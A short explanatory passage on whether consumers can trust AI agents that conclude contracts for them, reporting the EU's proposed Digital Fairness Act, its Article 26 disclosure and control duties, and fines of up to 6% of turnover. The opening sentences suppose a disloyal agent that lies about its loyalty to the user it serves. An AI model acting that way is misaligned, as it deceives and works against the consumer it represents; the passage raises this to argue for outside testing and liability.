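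Asking an agent whether it is loyal would not help the user, since a disloyal agent could give the same answer. A second agent from another company could check the first, but then the user would have to judge the second one. Reading more notices won't solve this problem, so either someone else has to test the agent or its maker has to lose money when it fails the user.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would add nearly twenty new obligations to EU consumer law, though the Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. Chargeflow reports that Article 26 covers contracts that AI agents conclude for consumers. It would require companies to disclose conflicts of interest and let consumers control the agent through settings, with fines of up to 6% of a company's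 worldwide turnover. Even if consumers never read the disclosures, the prospect of a fine would give companies a reason to take them seriously.
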